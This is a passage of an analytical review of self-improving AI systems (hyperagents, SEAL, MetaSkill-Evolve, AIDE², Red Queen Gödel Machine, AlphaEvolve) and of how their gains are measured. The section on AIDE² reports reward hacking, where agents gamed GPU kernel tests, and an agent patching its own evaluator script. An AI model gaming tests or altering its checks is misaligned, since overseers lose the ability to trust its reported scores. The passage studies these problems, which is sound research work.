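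| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

In the fixed-improver version, the initial improver makes every edit. The full system did significantly better on both tasks, so letting the improver change helped over a whole run. The archive mattered too, as it had for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine failed on both tasks because its diagnosis step prompts for improvements in coding ability. When the researchers rewrote that step for the new tasks, the machine's results came close to the hyperagents', and neither remaining difference was statistically significant. With so few runs, that doesn't rule out a real difference. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on paired results. If it compared five pairs of runs, a method would have to win all five to reach significance, because even one narrow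 loss raises the one-sided p-value from 1/32 to 2/32, or about 0.06.

The best agents also did slightly better than existing hand-written solutions. A reviewer prompt from an earlier project, AI Scientist-v2, scored 0.630 on paper review. On the robot task, a reward based only on height scored 0.348 and made the robot stand as tall as it could. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the customized Darwin Gödel Machine often got stuck on rewards that made it stand.

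On coding, hyperagents did no better than the Darwin Gödel Machine. After 80 rounds with the same models, their median score on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search rose from 14.0% to 34.0%, while the older system reached 38.0%. On the full benchmark, their median score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the older system reached 30.7%. The editable diagnosis step therefore didn't beat the hand-written one on coding, which the hand-written one was designed for, but it came fairly close without the human-written instructions.

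*MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the accounting firm PwC, includes a partial replication. Its reimplementation of the hyperagent loop scored a median of 28% on the full Polyglot benchmark over five runs. The improver ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while o3-mini still did the tasks. The newer improver model seems to have made little difference, although the reimplementation also added automatic checks on each edit.

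### Moving the improver to a new task

The comparison with a fixed improver doesn't show how good the later improvers were, because the two kinds of run soon worked on different agents. To test improvers directly, Zhang and colleagues measured imp@50, the gain that a frozen improver achieves by making 50 new agents. They used a task that the search hadn't included, which was grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The grader receives the problem, a reference solution, grading guidelines and a proposed solution, and awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

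The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five main runs. They chose it by the progress of its descendants, not by its own score. If αᵢ is the score of agent i and d is the number of generations from i to a descendant j, then the agent's growth score is

G(i) = average over all descendants j of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d.

Suppose an agent has two children that score 0.2 and 0.1 higher than it does, and a grandchild that scores 0.3 higher. After discounting, these gains are 0.12, 0.06 and 0.108, and their average, 0.096, is the agent's growth score. The discount favors agents whose descendants improve quickly, because the original agent contributes less to gains many generations later. The researchers considered only agents with at least three descendants.

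Starting from the initial task agent, the initial improver had a median imp@50 of 0.0, while the transferred hyperagents had a median of 0.630. Agents from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0, so they hadn't acquired a general skill at improving agents. For that test, however, the researchers went back to the original diagnosis step, which asks for better coding, so the result doesn't show how a diagnosis step rewritten for math grading would have done.

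Each transferred hyperagent included its own task agent as well as its improver, so either could have produced the gain. The four-way swap in the November revision separates their effects.

| What they transferred | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
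| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

This is direct evidence of improver gain. The first and third rows start from the same task agent, but the worst run with an evolved improver gained 0.55, while the best run with the initial improver gained 0.13. The evolved improvers had learned from paper review and robot training, so they weren't just repeating tricks for grading mathematics. The transferred task agents helped much less, and their effect was less reliable.

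The swap gave every improver 50 rounds but didn't equalize computing, since an evolved improver may call the model more often in each round. Zhang and colleagues describe a comparison with matched computing as a natural next step. Extra computing alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because in the main experiment the initial improver's median score on paper review was still 0.0 after 100 rounds.

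### The tools that the improver wrote

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to general tools that the hyperagents added to their own code without being asked. One of these, a performance tracker, saves each generation's score to a file, along with the task and the time. It reports the best, worst and average scores, and shows whether performance is rising by subtracting the average of the previous five scores from the average of the latest five.

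Another is a persistent memory, a file of dated notes that later generations can read. In one run, the notes recorded these results for paper review:

- Generation 55 was right about 63% of papers but too harsh, accepting only 25% of them.
- Generation 64 was right about 61% and more balanced.
- Generation 66 was right about only 52% and accepted 94%.

The agent concluded in its notes that generation 65 had overcorrected for harshness. It planned a prompt with explicit grounds for rejection, a default of rejecting borderline papers and a target accuracy of 62% to 64%.

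The hyperagents also wrote a check for lopsided predictions. In one case, it flagged a reviewer that accepted 99% of papers and was 49% accurate, about the same as guessing. After the improver corrected the problem, accuracy rose to 63%. Other code adjusted the improver's instructions to the number of rounds left, recommending fundamental changes when more than five remained and safe fixes when only one or two did.

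Some lessons were about how to instruct a language model. One generation told the reviewer to be "rigorous and critical", which proved unreliable. A later one concluded that models need "structured processes, not attitude instructions", and gave the reviewer a checklist of weaknesses and a rule for turning them into a decision. For the robot task, generation 8 added a list of the variables the simulator provides, which ended the failures caused by invented variable names.

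These are sensible engineering practices, and people usually build them into an improver from the start. The Darwin Gödel Machine's hand-written step, for example, shows the model a log of a failed task. The initial hyperagent had to discover that it should look at its test results before changing anything. One of its early additions was a function that reads recent result files, calculates the success rate and puts it in the improver's prompt. Much of the improver's gain could have come from looking at these results, which a person could have told it to do with a sentence in the opening instruction.

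The swap tests the improver as a whole, so the argument that the tracker and the memory matter is based on the researchers' reading of the code. Removing one tool at a time would show which ones matter.

Other evidence suggests that the self-written memory could be improved. Bhutani and colleagues added a shared record that briefly describes each past edit and lists the change in score that followed. Before each round, the improver receives up to five edits that helped and five that hurt, taken mostly from other branches of the archive. The median Polyglot score rose from 28% to 34%, and accuracy on a new task, judging risks in company accounts, rose from 0.45 to 0.55. Across all their tasks, the best agent appeared 1.7 to 2.9 times sooner than with ordinary hyperagents. Their system also drafts several edits in parallel, so the record may not account for all of these gains.

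### How much of the gain came from the output format

The starting agent scored zero on math grading, as it did on paper review, because its answers weren't in the required format. How to interpret the 0.620 therefore depends on how much of it came from fixing the format.

Guessing in the right format would score about 0.5 on paper review, so correct formatting could account for all but about 0.2 of the final 0.710. Of the five published edits behind the best reviewer, the second told the model to answer with exactly "accept" or "reject", and the next three changed how it judged papers.

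Random guessing among the four possible grades in math grading would score 0.25. The model can do much better with good instructions, since ProofAutoGrader, a hand-written grader that uses one long prompt, scored 0.670 on the same test tasks. The evolved improvers' median gain of 0.620 therefore brought the agent from unusable output to slightly below ProofAutoGrader's score.

The testing procedure also made the format hard to repair in small steps. An agent that got none of the first ten tasks right scored zero on the rest, so an edit that fixed half the problem scored no better than one that fixed nothing. Under these conditions, an improver that reads error messages has a very large advantage over one that doesn't. The swap shows that the evolved improvers had this kind of advantage, but it is little evidence of how they would compare when editing an agent that already works.

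One experiment started from a working agent, ProofAutoGrader. The researchers gave it to a transferred improver as its task agent and ran the full system for 200 rounds. The best new grader scored 0.700 on the 100 test tasks, against 0.670 for the original. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. ProofAutoGrader had tended to treat partly correct solutions as either completely right or worthless. The new grader recognized 43 solutions as almost correct, up from 13, and 72 as partly correct, up from 47, but it missed a few more of the fully correct ones.

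This is a real gain in task performance, of the kind an expert might be pleased to get by rewriting a prompt. But it is far smaller than 0.620, and the full benchmark includes the tasks used in the search. Showing that the improver itself got better would have required starting the initial improver from ProofAutoGrader as well. The original grader scored 11 points higher on the 100 test tasks than on the whole benchmark, which shows how much luck can affect a test of this size.

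The transfer test also doesn't show a recursive gain, because the improvers stayed frozen while they worked. The transfer results would look the same if one early edit, such as one that made the improver read test results, had produced nearly all of the improver's gain and later edits had added nothing.

### An outside test on games

In other experiments, hyperagents got better at their tasks while their improvers stayed the same. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran hyperagents on six games, including combat, farming and puzzle games, and used a language model to classify the changes that survived to the end. None of the 345 changes affected the improver, although the system had permission to edit everything. The agents still improved on new levels of the same difficulty in five of the six games.

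Xu and colleagues then applied the same method to an existing scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, and explicitly allowed changes to the improver. On the combat game, between 20.5% and 45.2% of the surviving changes now affected the improver, depending on the model. The table shows the scores on new levels with a DeepSeek model.

| Version | Combat score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness, unmodified | 0.751 |
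| After improvement with a fixed improver | 1.207 |
| After improvement with an editable improver | 1.326 |

The fixed improver achieved about four-fifths of the total gain. The remaining fifth may be due to a better improver, but it comes from one game, and the two versions again worked on different agents. The ordinary hyperagents from the first experiment, which started from another scaffold, reached 1.433 without any surviving changes to their improver.

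The results may differ from those of the original study because the starting points differed. Zhang and colleagues began with an improver that had almost no instructions, which left much to improve. The game benchmark gave the improver feedback after every new game, so one of the most useful early changes was less necessary. If so, the benefit of an editable improver depends heavily on how much its designers left out.

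### A head start or a faster rate

The November revision of *Hyperagents* still states that its self-improvements can compound across runs. The evidence is a longer experiment on math grading, in which the improver could keep editing itself for 200 rounds. Systems that started from the transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (confidence interval 0.550 to 0.720), and those that started from the initial agent reached 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680). The difference wasn't statistically significant.

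Even a clear difference in final scores could mean either that earlier experience gave the transferred system a head start or that the system now improves faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a system starting from scratch needs 80 rounds to reach a score of 0.5 and a transferred one needs only 20. If both then need 40 more rounds to reach 0.6, the transferred system had a head start of 60 rounds but now improves no faster than the first. If it needs only 10 more rounds, it is improving faster. Compounding would also require each new improver to increase the advantage of the one before it.

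The results suggest that transfer gave systems a head start more than a faster rate of improvement. Transfer gave a lead of about 0.63 after 50 rounds with frozen improvers, but only 0.03 after 200 rounds with editable ones. By then, the systems that started from scratch had nearly caught up, presumably because they had made many of the same discoveries. The transferred systems scored only about 0.01 higher than in the 50-round result, despite having 150 more rounds and being able to edit their improvers.

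A ceiling on scores could also have hidden a faster rate of improvement. Both groups' medians ended near ProofAutoGrader's 0.670, and the run that started from ProofAutoGrader reached only 0.700, so o4-mini may not be able to grade much better than this with any scaffold. Zhang and colleagues also report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and the scoring never change. An experiment that has reached a plateau can't confirm compounding or rule it out on a harder task.

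The comparison also leaves out the 100 rounds already spent on other tasks in the runs that produced the transferred hyperagents. With those included, the systems with transfer used 300 rounds and the others used 200. The extra 100 rounds weren't wasted, since they also produced a paper reviewer and a designer of robot rewards, but they are a lot for a lead of 0.03.

Hyperagents claims less in its introduction than the word "compound" suggests. It says that its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", and describes such improvement as a long-term motivation. Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard for compounding, which requires a series of swap tests in which the gains from the improver grow over time, with the total cost stated.

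Such a series looks feasible. The researchers estimate that a 100-round run on paper review and robots uses about 83.6 million tokens, 33 million for editing the agents and the rest for testing them. At the same rate for edits, one 50-round transfer test on math grading would use about 22 million. Testing improvers from rounds 25, 50, 75 and 100 of each of the five main runs, once each, would use about 440 million tokens, roughly as many as the runs themselves. The results would show whether the improvers were still getting better late in the run or had made their whole gain near the beginning.

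### Letting agents choose the parents

In the main experiments, the hyperagents could edit how they made new agents but not how the system chose which agents to build on. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let them rewrite the selection code, which initially chose parent agents at random. The scores below are averages across paper review and robot reward design.

| Rule for choosing parents | Median test score | 95% confidence interval |
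|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Written by the researchers | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The agents seem to have improved on random choice without matching the hand-written rule.

In all five runs, they quickly adopted versions of a standard method called upper confidence bound selection. It adds a bonus to each agent's score, in this case

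w × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1)),

where N is the total number of children in the archive, n is the number that this agent has produced, and w sets the strength of the bonus. With 20 children in the archive, an agent with none of its own gets a bonus of about 1.74w, and an agent with five gets 0.71w. The search therefore tries neglected agents without ignoring the scores. Researchers published this method in 2002, so the base model had probably learned it in training.

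Later edits added more bonuses for variety, recency and past success, and some runs increased exploration whenever progress stalled. The researchers suspect that this complexity made the rules too sensitive to work reliably. Another weakness is that the newest agent's code chooses the parents for the whole archive, so one bad edit to that code can misdirect the next round of the search, even if the archive still holds better agents.

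## Systems that learn to revise training data, skills, research agents and evaluators

Hyperagents rewrite their scaffolds, but the base model's weights never change and people choose the evaluator. Some other systems change the weights or the evaluator, and others focus on one step of the improvement procedure. In these systems, a model learns to write its own training data, a reviser rewrites its own instructions, one research agent rewrites another, or the evaluator changes during the search.

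### Learning to write training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own fine-tuning data. Their system, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of facts that follow from the text. SEAL then fine-tunes a copy of the model on these notes and tests the copy on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again.

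The outer loop trains the model's note-writing. For each passage, the model writes several sets of notes, and the program tests each set by fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on it. The model then trains on the sets that led to the best answers, which makes it more likely to write similar notes. The program discards the fine-tuned copies, so only the note-writing skill carries over to the next round.

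Zweiger and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model.

| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before outer-loop training | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after two outer rounds | 47.0% |

The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% compares an earlier and a later note-writer on the same passages, which is close to a test of improver gain. However, the same model writes the notes and learns from them, so the outer loop may have changed how well it learns as well as how well it writes. Training the original model on the later model's notes would separate these effects. The GPT-4.1 result suggests that better notes could account for the whole gain, because GPT-4.1's notes raised the score almost as much without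 any outer-loop training.

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on ARC puzzles. It picked training settings, such as the learning rate, and ways of altering the example grids. The share of its choices that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because they were solvable with the right settings.

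SEAL learns to write better training data, but its reinforcement learning method, prompts and test questions stay fixed. Because the process that teaches it to write that data doesn't improve, SEAL can't show a recursive gain.

SEAL also gradually lost accuracy on earlier passages when it kept its fine-tuned weights and trained on one passage after another. The outer loop does not discourage this forgetting, because it rewards only answers about the current passage. A scaffold can keep an old tool while adding a new one, but an update to the weights can damage skills that nobody is testing. Each set of notes also takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because SEAL has to fine-tune a model on the notes before scoring them.

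### Learning to revise skills

Many agents now use skills, which are text files of instructions for a type of task. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises both these files and its procedure for revising them. Five agents make these revisions, all running on the same frozen model, Gemma-4 31B. One diagnoses a failure, one looks up related past edits, one decides how many new versions to try, one proposes the edits and one writes them into the file. Each agent follows its own instruction file, and the five files together form the meta-skill.

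The task skill changes in every round. The agents take the worst failure from a batch of training tasks, edit the skill and test the new versions on validation tasks. The meta-skill changes every second round. The system first calculates how much the latest versions improved on their parents:

P(m | s) = average over the K new versions of [U(s′) − U(s)],

where m is the meta-skill, s the parent skill, s′ a new version and U the validation score. It combines this figure with the recent diagnoses and results in a report that looks like one more failed task. The same five agents then work on that report and rewrite all five of their own instruction files. Their roles, their order and the timing of the updates stay fixed.

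The published comparisons use two question-answering benchmarks, OfficeQA and SealQA, and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The standard run has only five rounds and two updates to the meta-skill, so a revised meta-skill guides three rounds at most.

| Version | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill file | 31.78% | 29.17% | 92.31% |
| Hand-written skill, never revised | 36.09% | 29.41% | 90.38% |
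| Revised skill, fixed reviser | 48.94% | 37.21% | 92.31% |
| Full system | 55.32% | 45.26% | 94.23% |
| Full system, no sharing between branches | 39.84% | 41.44% | 92.31% |
| Full system, one more round and meta-skill update | 48.94% | 44.14% | 90.38% |

The fixed reviser accounts for most of the gain on OfficeQA and about half on SealQA. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest, 6.38 and 8.05 points respectively, to changes in the meta-skill. But the fixed reviser also couldn't use ideas from other branches of the search, and it could try only one new version per round, while the full system could try three.

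The last two rows raise further doubts. On OfficeQA, when neither reviser could share between branches, the changing one scored nine points lower than the fixed one. Adding one more round and one more update lowered the full system's score to exactly that of the fixed version. Either revising the meta-skill often does harm, or scores vary between runs by about as much as the claimed gain. None of these comparisons tests an early and a late meta-skill from the same starting skill.

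### Learning from the effects of past revisions

MetaSkill-Evolve judges its reviser by how much the skills in a branch improve. This brings back the diagonal problem, because a weak reviser can look good if it happens to work on a skill that is easy to improve. *Learning from Revision Consequences* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, hindsight meta-experience distillation (HMED), that addresses this by running a small swap test inside the loop.

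When HMED proposes a change to its meta-skill, it goes back to the search that prompted the change and restores the skill files and history as they were at the start. It then runs the search again from that point, once with the old meta-skill m and once with the new one m′. If g is the improvement in the best score during a search S, the effect of the change from starting state x is

Δ(x) = g(S(x, m′)) − g(S(x, m)).

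HMED repeats the comparison from one other state and adopts the new meta-skill if the average Δ is positive. It also records each change and its results, even for changes it rejects, and later revisions can draw on these records.

In one run, the new meta-skill raised a score from 0.80 to 0.84 from one starting state, while the old one produced no gain. The two tied from the other starting state. Each result came from a single two-step search, so the difference could easily be due to chance. HMED adopted the change, and the next revision added a rule to try two new versions with different kinds of edit after a gain of 0.05 or less.

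The restarted searches showed that a branch's success, the usual signal, was a poor guide to whether its reviser had improved. Feng and colleagues checked how often the original branch result and the matched comparison agreed on whether a revision helped or hurt. Excluding ties, they agreed in 18 of 33 cases on ALFWorld and 6 of 24 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Agreement in about half the cases would be expected by chance. Noise in the short reruns probably explains some of the mismatch.

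Feng and colleagues' ablations don't include a fixed reviser. The nearest comparison is with SkillEvolver, a separate system that revises task skills but not its method of revision. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld with Qwen3-32B.

| Version | ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| SkillEvolver | 49.25% |
| MetaSkill-Evolve | 51.49% |
| HMED | 54.11% |
| HMED, records withheld from later revisions | 49.25% |
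| HMED, records contain only final results | 51.49% |
| HMED, comparisons not tied to the original event | 47.76% |

Without the records, HMED did no better than SkillEvolver, even though it still used matched comparisons to decide which changes to keep, so the benefit seems to come from learning why revisions worked. HMED had the highest average in all six combinations of two models and three benchmarks, while MetaSkill-Evolve beat SkillEvolver in four. HMED's largest margin over SkillEvolver was on a biomedical benchmark where DeepSeek-v4-Flash both did the tasks and graded the answers.

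To test the learned revisers directly, Feng and colleagues also froze each system's meta-skill, reset its skill files and let it run one new round of skill discovery on other ALFWorld tasks. With Qwen3-32B, the resulting skills solved 50.41% of a further set of tasks for HMED, 49.25% for MetaSkill-Evolve and 42.54% for SkillEvolver. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the figures were 76.67%, 76.12% and 73.13%. What HMED and MetaSkill-Evolve learned about revising therefore seems to carry over to new tasks. However, the test did not include HMED's unrevised meta-skill as a control, so part of the lead over SkillEvolver may come from the systems' original design.

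### A research agent rewritten in eight days

The company Weco AI built AIDE², a system for machine learning research in which an inner agent edits code to raise a score and an outer agent edits the inner agent. Weco first reported on it in July 2026, and Srikanth and colleagues published a full paper in September.

The inner agent began as AIDE₀, a simplified version of Weco's AIDE agent. It builds a tree of candidate programs and always works on the highest-scoring one. The outer agent is AIDE-human, a production agent that Weco's engineers developed over two years. In each step, the outer agent rewrites the best inner agent so far, and the system tests the result on three kinds of work: training models, designing heuristics for puzzle-like optimization problems, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. The inner agent sees one set of scores while it works but is graded on hidden data.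 The outer agent, both base models, the tasks and the rule for keeping a rewrite stayed the same throughout the main run.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The program accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing AIDE-human's 0.749. The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself, because Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that 99 proposals that changed nothing would still set about 4.2 new records through random error. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged 4.3.

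Tests on other benchmarks provide much better evidence. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, matched or beat AIDE-human on all four benchmarks, which covered programming contests, machine learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. Weather forecasting was unlike any of the selection tasks. On that benchmark, AIDE₈₅ and an earlier agent from the run, AIDE₄₇, found the same family of improvements to a physics-based model in all three attempts, while AIDE₀ and AIDE-human each found a comparable one in at most one attempt.

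The new research agents produced better programs than the old ones when both started from the same code, used the same model and worked within the same limits. This is a clear case of improver gain, because the research agents are themselves improvers.

Srikanth and colleagues report that AIDE₈₅, unlike AIDE₀, labels each draft with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite". It usually chooses the strategy by the same kind of upper confidence bound rule that hyperagents adopted for choosing parents. Every fifth step, it takes the best program so far and continues it under a different strategy. It also reads a short summary of recent attempts instead of the full history. Its prompts were typically about 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on the machine learning competitions and about 50 times shorter on the programming contests, which left more of the budget for further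 attempts.

AIDE₈₅ includes a patch to the evaluator, whose scoring script used to crash on every test case if any single case failed. The repair was legitimate, but it may have raised the agent's score without making the agent better at research. The tests on other benchmarks avoid this problem.

### Weco's levels and the outer role

Weco ranks self-improving systems on a scale of four levels. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a blog post about the July report, Weco claims Level 1, "Net Positive", for AIDE², which means a sustained series of improvements that carry over to new tasks and beat a fair human baseline on a fixed budget. Weco didn't claim Level 2, "Ignition", which requires the improved agent to be a better improver than its predecessor. For research agents, Level 1 corresponds to an improver gain and Level 2 to a recursive gain. iCompaas, which offers a tool for running improvement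 loops, says that on this scale the frozen part moves further up the system but never disappears.

No improved agent took over the outer role during the eight-day run. AIDE₄₇ did so only in the separate ignition test, where its final scores were nearly equal to AIDE-human's. On average, AIDE₄₇ got close to its final score after about 20 steps and AIDE-human after about 40. AIDE₄₇ might therefore be a faster improver, but Srikanth and colleagues don't claim this based on three runs each.

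The test also compared AIDE₄₇ with AIDE-human, a strong agent from outside its lineage. This is the right comparison for Weco's decision about whether to promote the new agent. A test of whether self-improvement made AIDE₄₇ better at improving research agents should compare it with AIDE₀, the agent it evolved from. AIDE₄₇ could beat AIDE₀ in the outer role, which would be a recursive gain, and still only tie with AIDE-human.

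### Less reward hacking without a reward for it

A loop that selects for high scores could easily produce agents that cheat. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this with a task that wasn't used for selection. Each agent tried to speed up GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips, in an isolated test. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs and judged whether the agent had gamed the test by how much of the speedup remained.

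| Agent | Reward hacking rate in 38 cases |
|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 55% |
| AIDE₄₇ | 39% |
| AIDE₈₅ | 32% |
| AIDE-human | 39% |

These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases, so AIDE₈₅ leads AIDE-human by only three cases. Noqta gives somewhat different figures from the July report: 63% for the first agent, 34% for the last and 42% for AIDE-human.

Hidden grading is a plausible cause, since an agent gains nothing from exploiting its visible score when its work is graded on other data. Every coding prompt in AIDE₈₅ also reminds the model that a hidden test will decide its score. The researchers didn't establish which rewrites lowered the rate. At least one apparent safeguard, a penalty on suspiciously high scores, never changed which program the agent chose when they replayed it on the test runs.

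### Evaluators that change during the search

All of these systems keep the final evaluator fixed, which limits how far they can improve. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. Some tasks, such as writing scientific papers, have no benchmark at all. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

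Each version in the archive contains task agents, evaluators and an improver that can edit all of them, including itself. The search is divided into epochs, and a single frozen evaluator judges all the work within each epoch, such as papers produced by the writing agents. During the epoch, the search also tests new evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. The best new evaluator replaces the current one at the end of the epoch if it performs better.

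To allow for luck, the system compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy instead of their raw accuracy. An evaluator's score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are its numbers of correct and incorrect judgments. An evaluator that is right 9 times out of 10 scores about 0.64, and one that is right 45 times out of 50 scores about 0.80.

After replacing an evaluator, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one and regrades old work only when the search returns to it. When Iacob and colleagues left the old scores in place, replacing the evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search.

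### Why a changing evaluator makes progress harder to measure

When a stricter reviewer takes over, a writer's acceptance rate could fall from 80% to 50% even if its papers are as good as before or better. The system can compare reviewers across epochs because it scores them against the same known answers, and it can compare coders because it scores them on the same software tests. It can't compare paper writers this way because their reviewers change, so it identifies the best writer of each epoch, and the researchers later use a fixed panel of reviewers to compare those writers.

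Even a fixed panel's judgments are only relative. Four AI reviewers judged 100 papers by each writer in the table. The baseline keeps its evaluator fixed and combines hyperagents' editable code with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search.

| Reviewer | Baseline writer | Co-evolved writer, similar search cost | Best co-evolved writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Published hyperagent | 12% | 43% | 40% |
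| Baseline's reviewer | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Co-evolved reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% |

All four AI reviewers preferred the co-evolved writers, though the one using a hand-written prompt preferred them only slightly. But the best writer's acceptance rate was 5% with one reviewer and 86% with another. No people reviewed the papers, so the results show only that the writers got better at satisfying AI reviewers, which may share preferences that people don't have.

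Keeping the evaluator fixed would not solve the problem. In an ablation, a reviewer that never changed was right on 78.2% of papers with known decisions, against 95.0% for the full system's reviewer, though the second figure has a margin of about 10 points. The fixed version still looks better by each run's own scores, because by the end its reviewer accepted all 75 of its writer's validation papers, while the full system's reviewer accepted 90.1% of its own writer's.

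An evolved judge can also favor agents that evolved with it. Three graders gave the best co-evolved agent for writing mathematical proofs an average of 4.33 points out of 7, and gave a system designed by people 4.07. One of the graders came from the same search as the agent. Without that grader, the agent averaged 4.03 and the system designed by people averaged 4.08.

Coding provides firmer evidence because software tests determine the final score. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best co-evolved coder passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the baseline's best passed 21 (75.0%). But the search for the co-evolved coder had used about 587 million tokens by that point, compared with 429 million for the baseline.

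Better evaluation probably doesn't explain the difference. The system found its best coder after three changes of code reviewer, and these early reviewers approved nearly every patch, including most of the faulty ones. Iacob and colleagues note that such reviewers give the search almost no signal. The gain might instead have come from chance or from edits to code that the coder and the reviewer share, which made up most of the edits.

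The last reviewer improved on the earlier ones. On 337 patches that it and an earlier reviewer had both judged, it approved 19% of the faulty patches, compared with the earlier reviewer's 85%. It was also much harsher, approving only 47% of the working patches, compared with 89%. Iacob and colleagues' comparisons don't include a similar test of early and late improvers on the same work, so they don't show whether late versions edit agents better than early ones.

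In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system works toward a fixed external standard, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard and no external standard stays fixed. The Red Queen Gödel Machine falls between the two because its evaluators change, but known answers determine which evaluator takes over.

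Iacob and colleagues loosened even that constraint in one experiment. The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones, so they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at about the same rate, roughly 30%, but its accuracy on human papers was 80%, four points below that of the best earlier reviewer in the run. Whether it is the better evaluator depends on how much equal acceptance rates should count relative to accuracy, and the researchers set those weights.

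## AI developers using their models to build the next ones

The newer models that outscored the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent came from a much larger loop. Staff at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use their current models to write code, run experiments and analyze results as they build the next model, which they then use in the same way.

In this loop, the improver is the whole organization, including its people, its models and the computers that run its experiments. It shows an improver gain, whatever the cause, if it can produce a better model than before from the same starting point and budget. But companies' budgets change, and they hire people, buy chips and learn from competitors while their models improve. Measuring AI's contribution would require knowing how fast the same company, with the same staff and chips, would have progressed with last year's models, and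 nobody has run that comparison.

The diagonal problem also applies to a whole company. A company works on different models in 2026 than it did in 2024, so a year of fast progress may mean that it got better at research, or that an easy improvement became possible.

### AlphaEvolve and the code that trains Gemini

*AlphaEvolve* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an agent that evolves programs. Gemini models propose edits to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and later prompts draw on an archive of earlier versions. People write the evaluator and choose which code the agent may change.

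Researchers applied AlphaEvolve to a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel splits the matrices into blocks that suit the chip, using rules that engineers had written. AlphaEvolve found rules that made the kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. In this case, the cause of the speedup is clear because engineers can time the same training code with the old and new rules.

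The two percentages also show why the saving was small. If the kernel takes up a fraction f of training time, running it 1.23 times as fast saves

f × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19f.

A 1% saving therefore implies that the kernel took about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than about 5%.

Gemini thus helped to train its own successors, but this feedback loop is weak. A 90-day training run would finish less than a day early. Google could instead use the saved time for about 1% more training, which would hardly change how well the next Gemini finds faster kernels. The researchers described the gains as moderate and said that feeding them back into a better AlphaEvolve takes months.

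### What the companies count

Models now contribute to far more of the development work than one kernel, and developers have published many figures about it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) covers its Claude models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) cover its coding agents. Most of the figures in these reports describe how much work the models do or how often they succeed at it, not how fast each company's models improve.

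| Company and measure | Earlier | Later | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | Activity |
| Anthropic: merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Activity |
| Anthropic: research and development work that Claude led | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Activity |
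| OpenAI: agent workdays per human workday | Under 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 | Activity |
| OpenAI: median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | Over $600, mid-August 2026 | $2,400, October 2026 | Activity |
| OpenAI: two-to-four-hour research tasks completed unaided | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | Task success |
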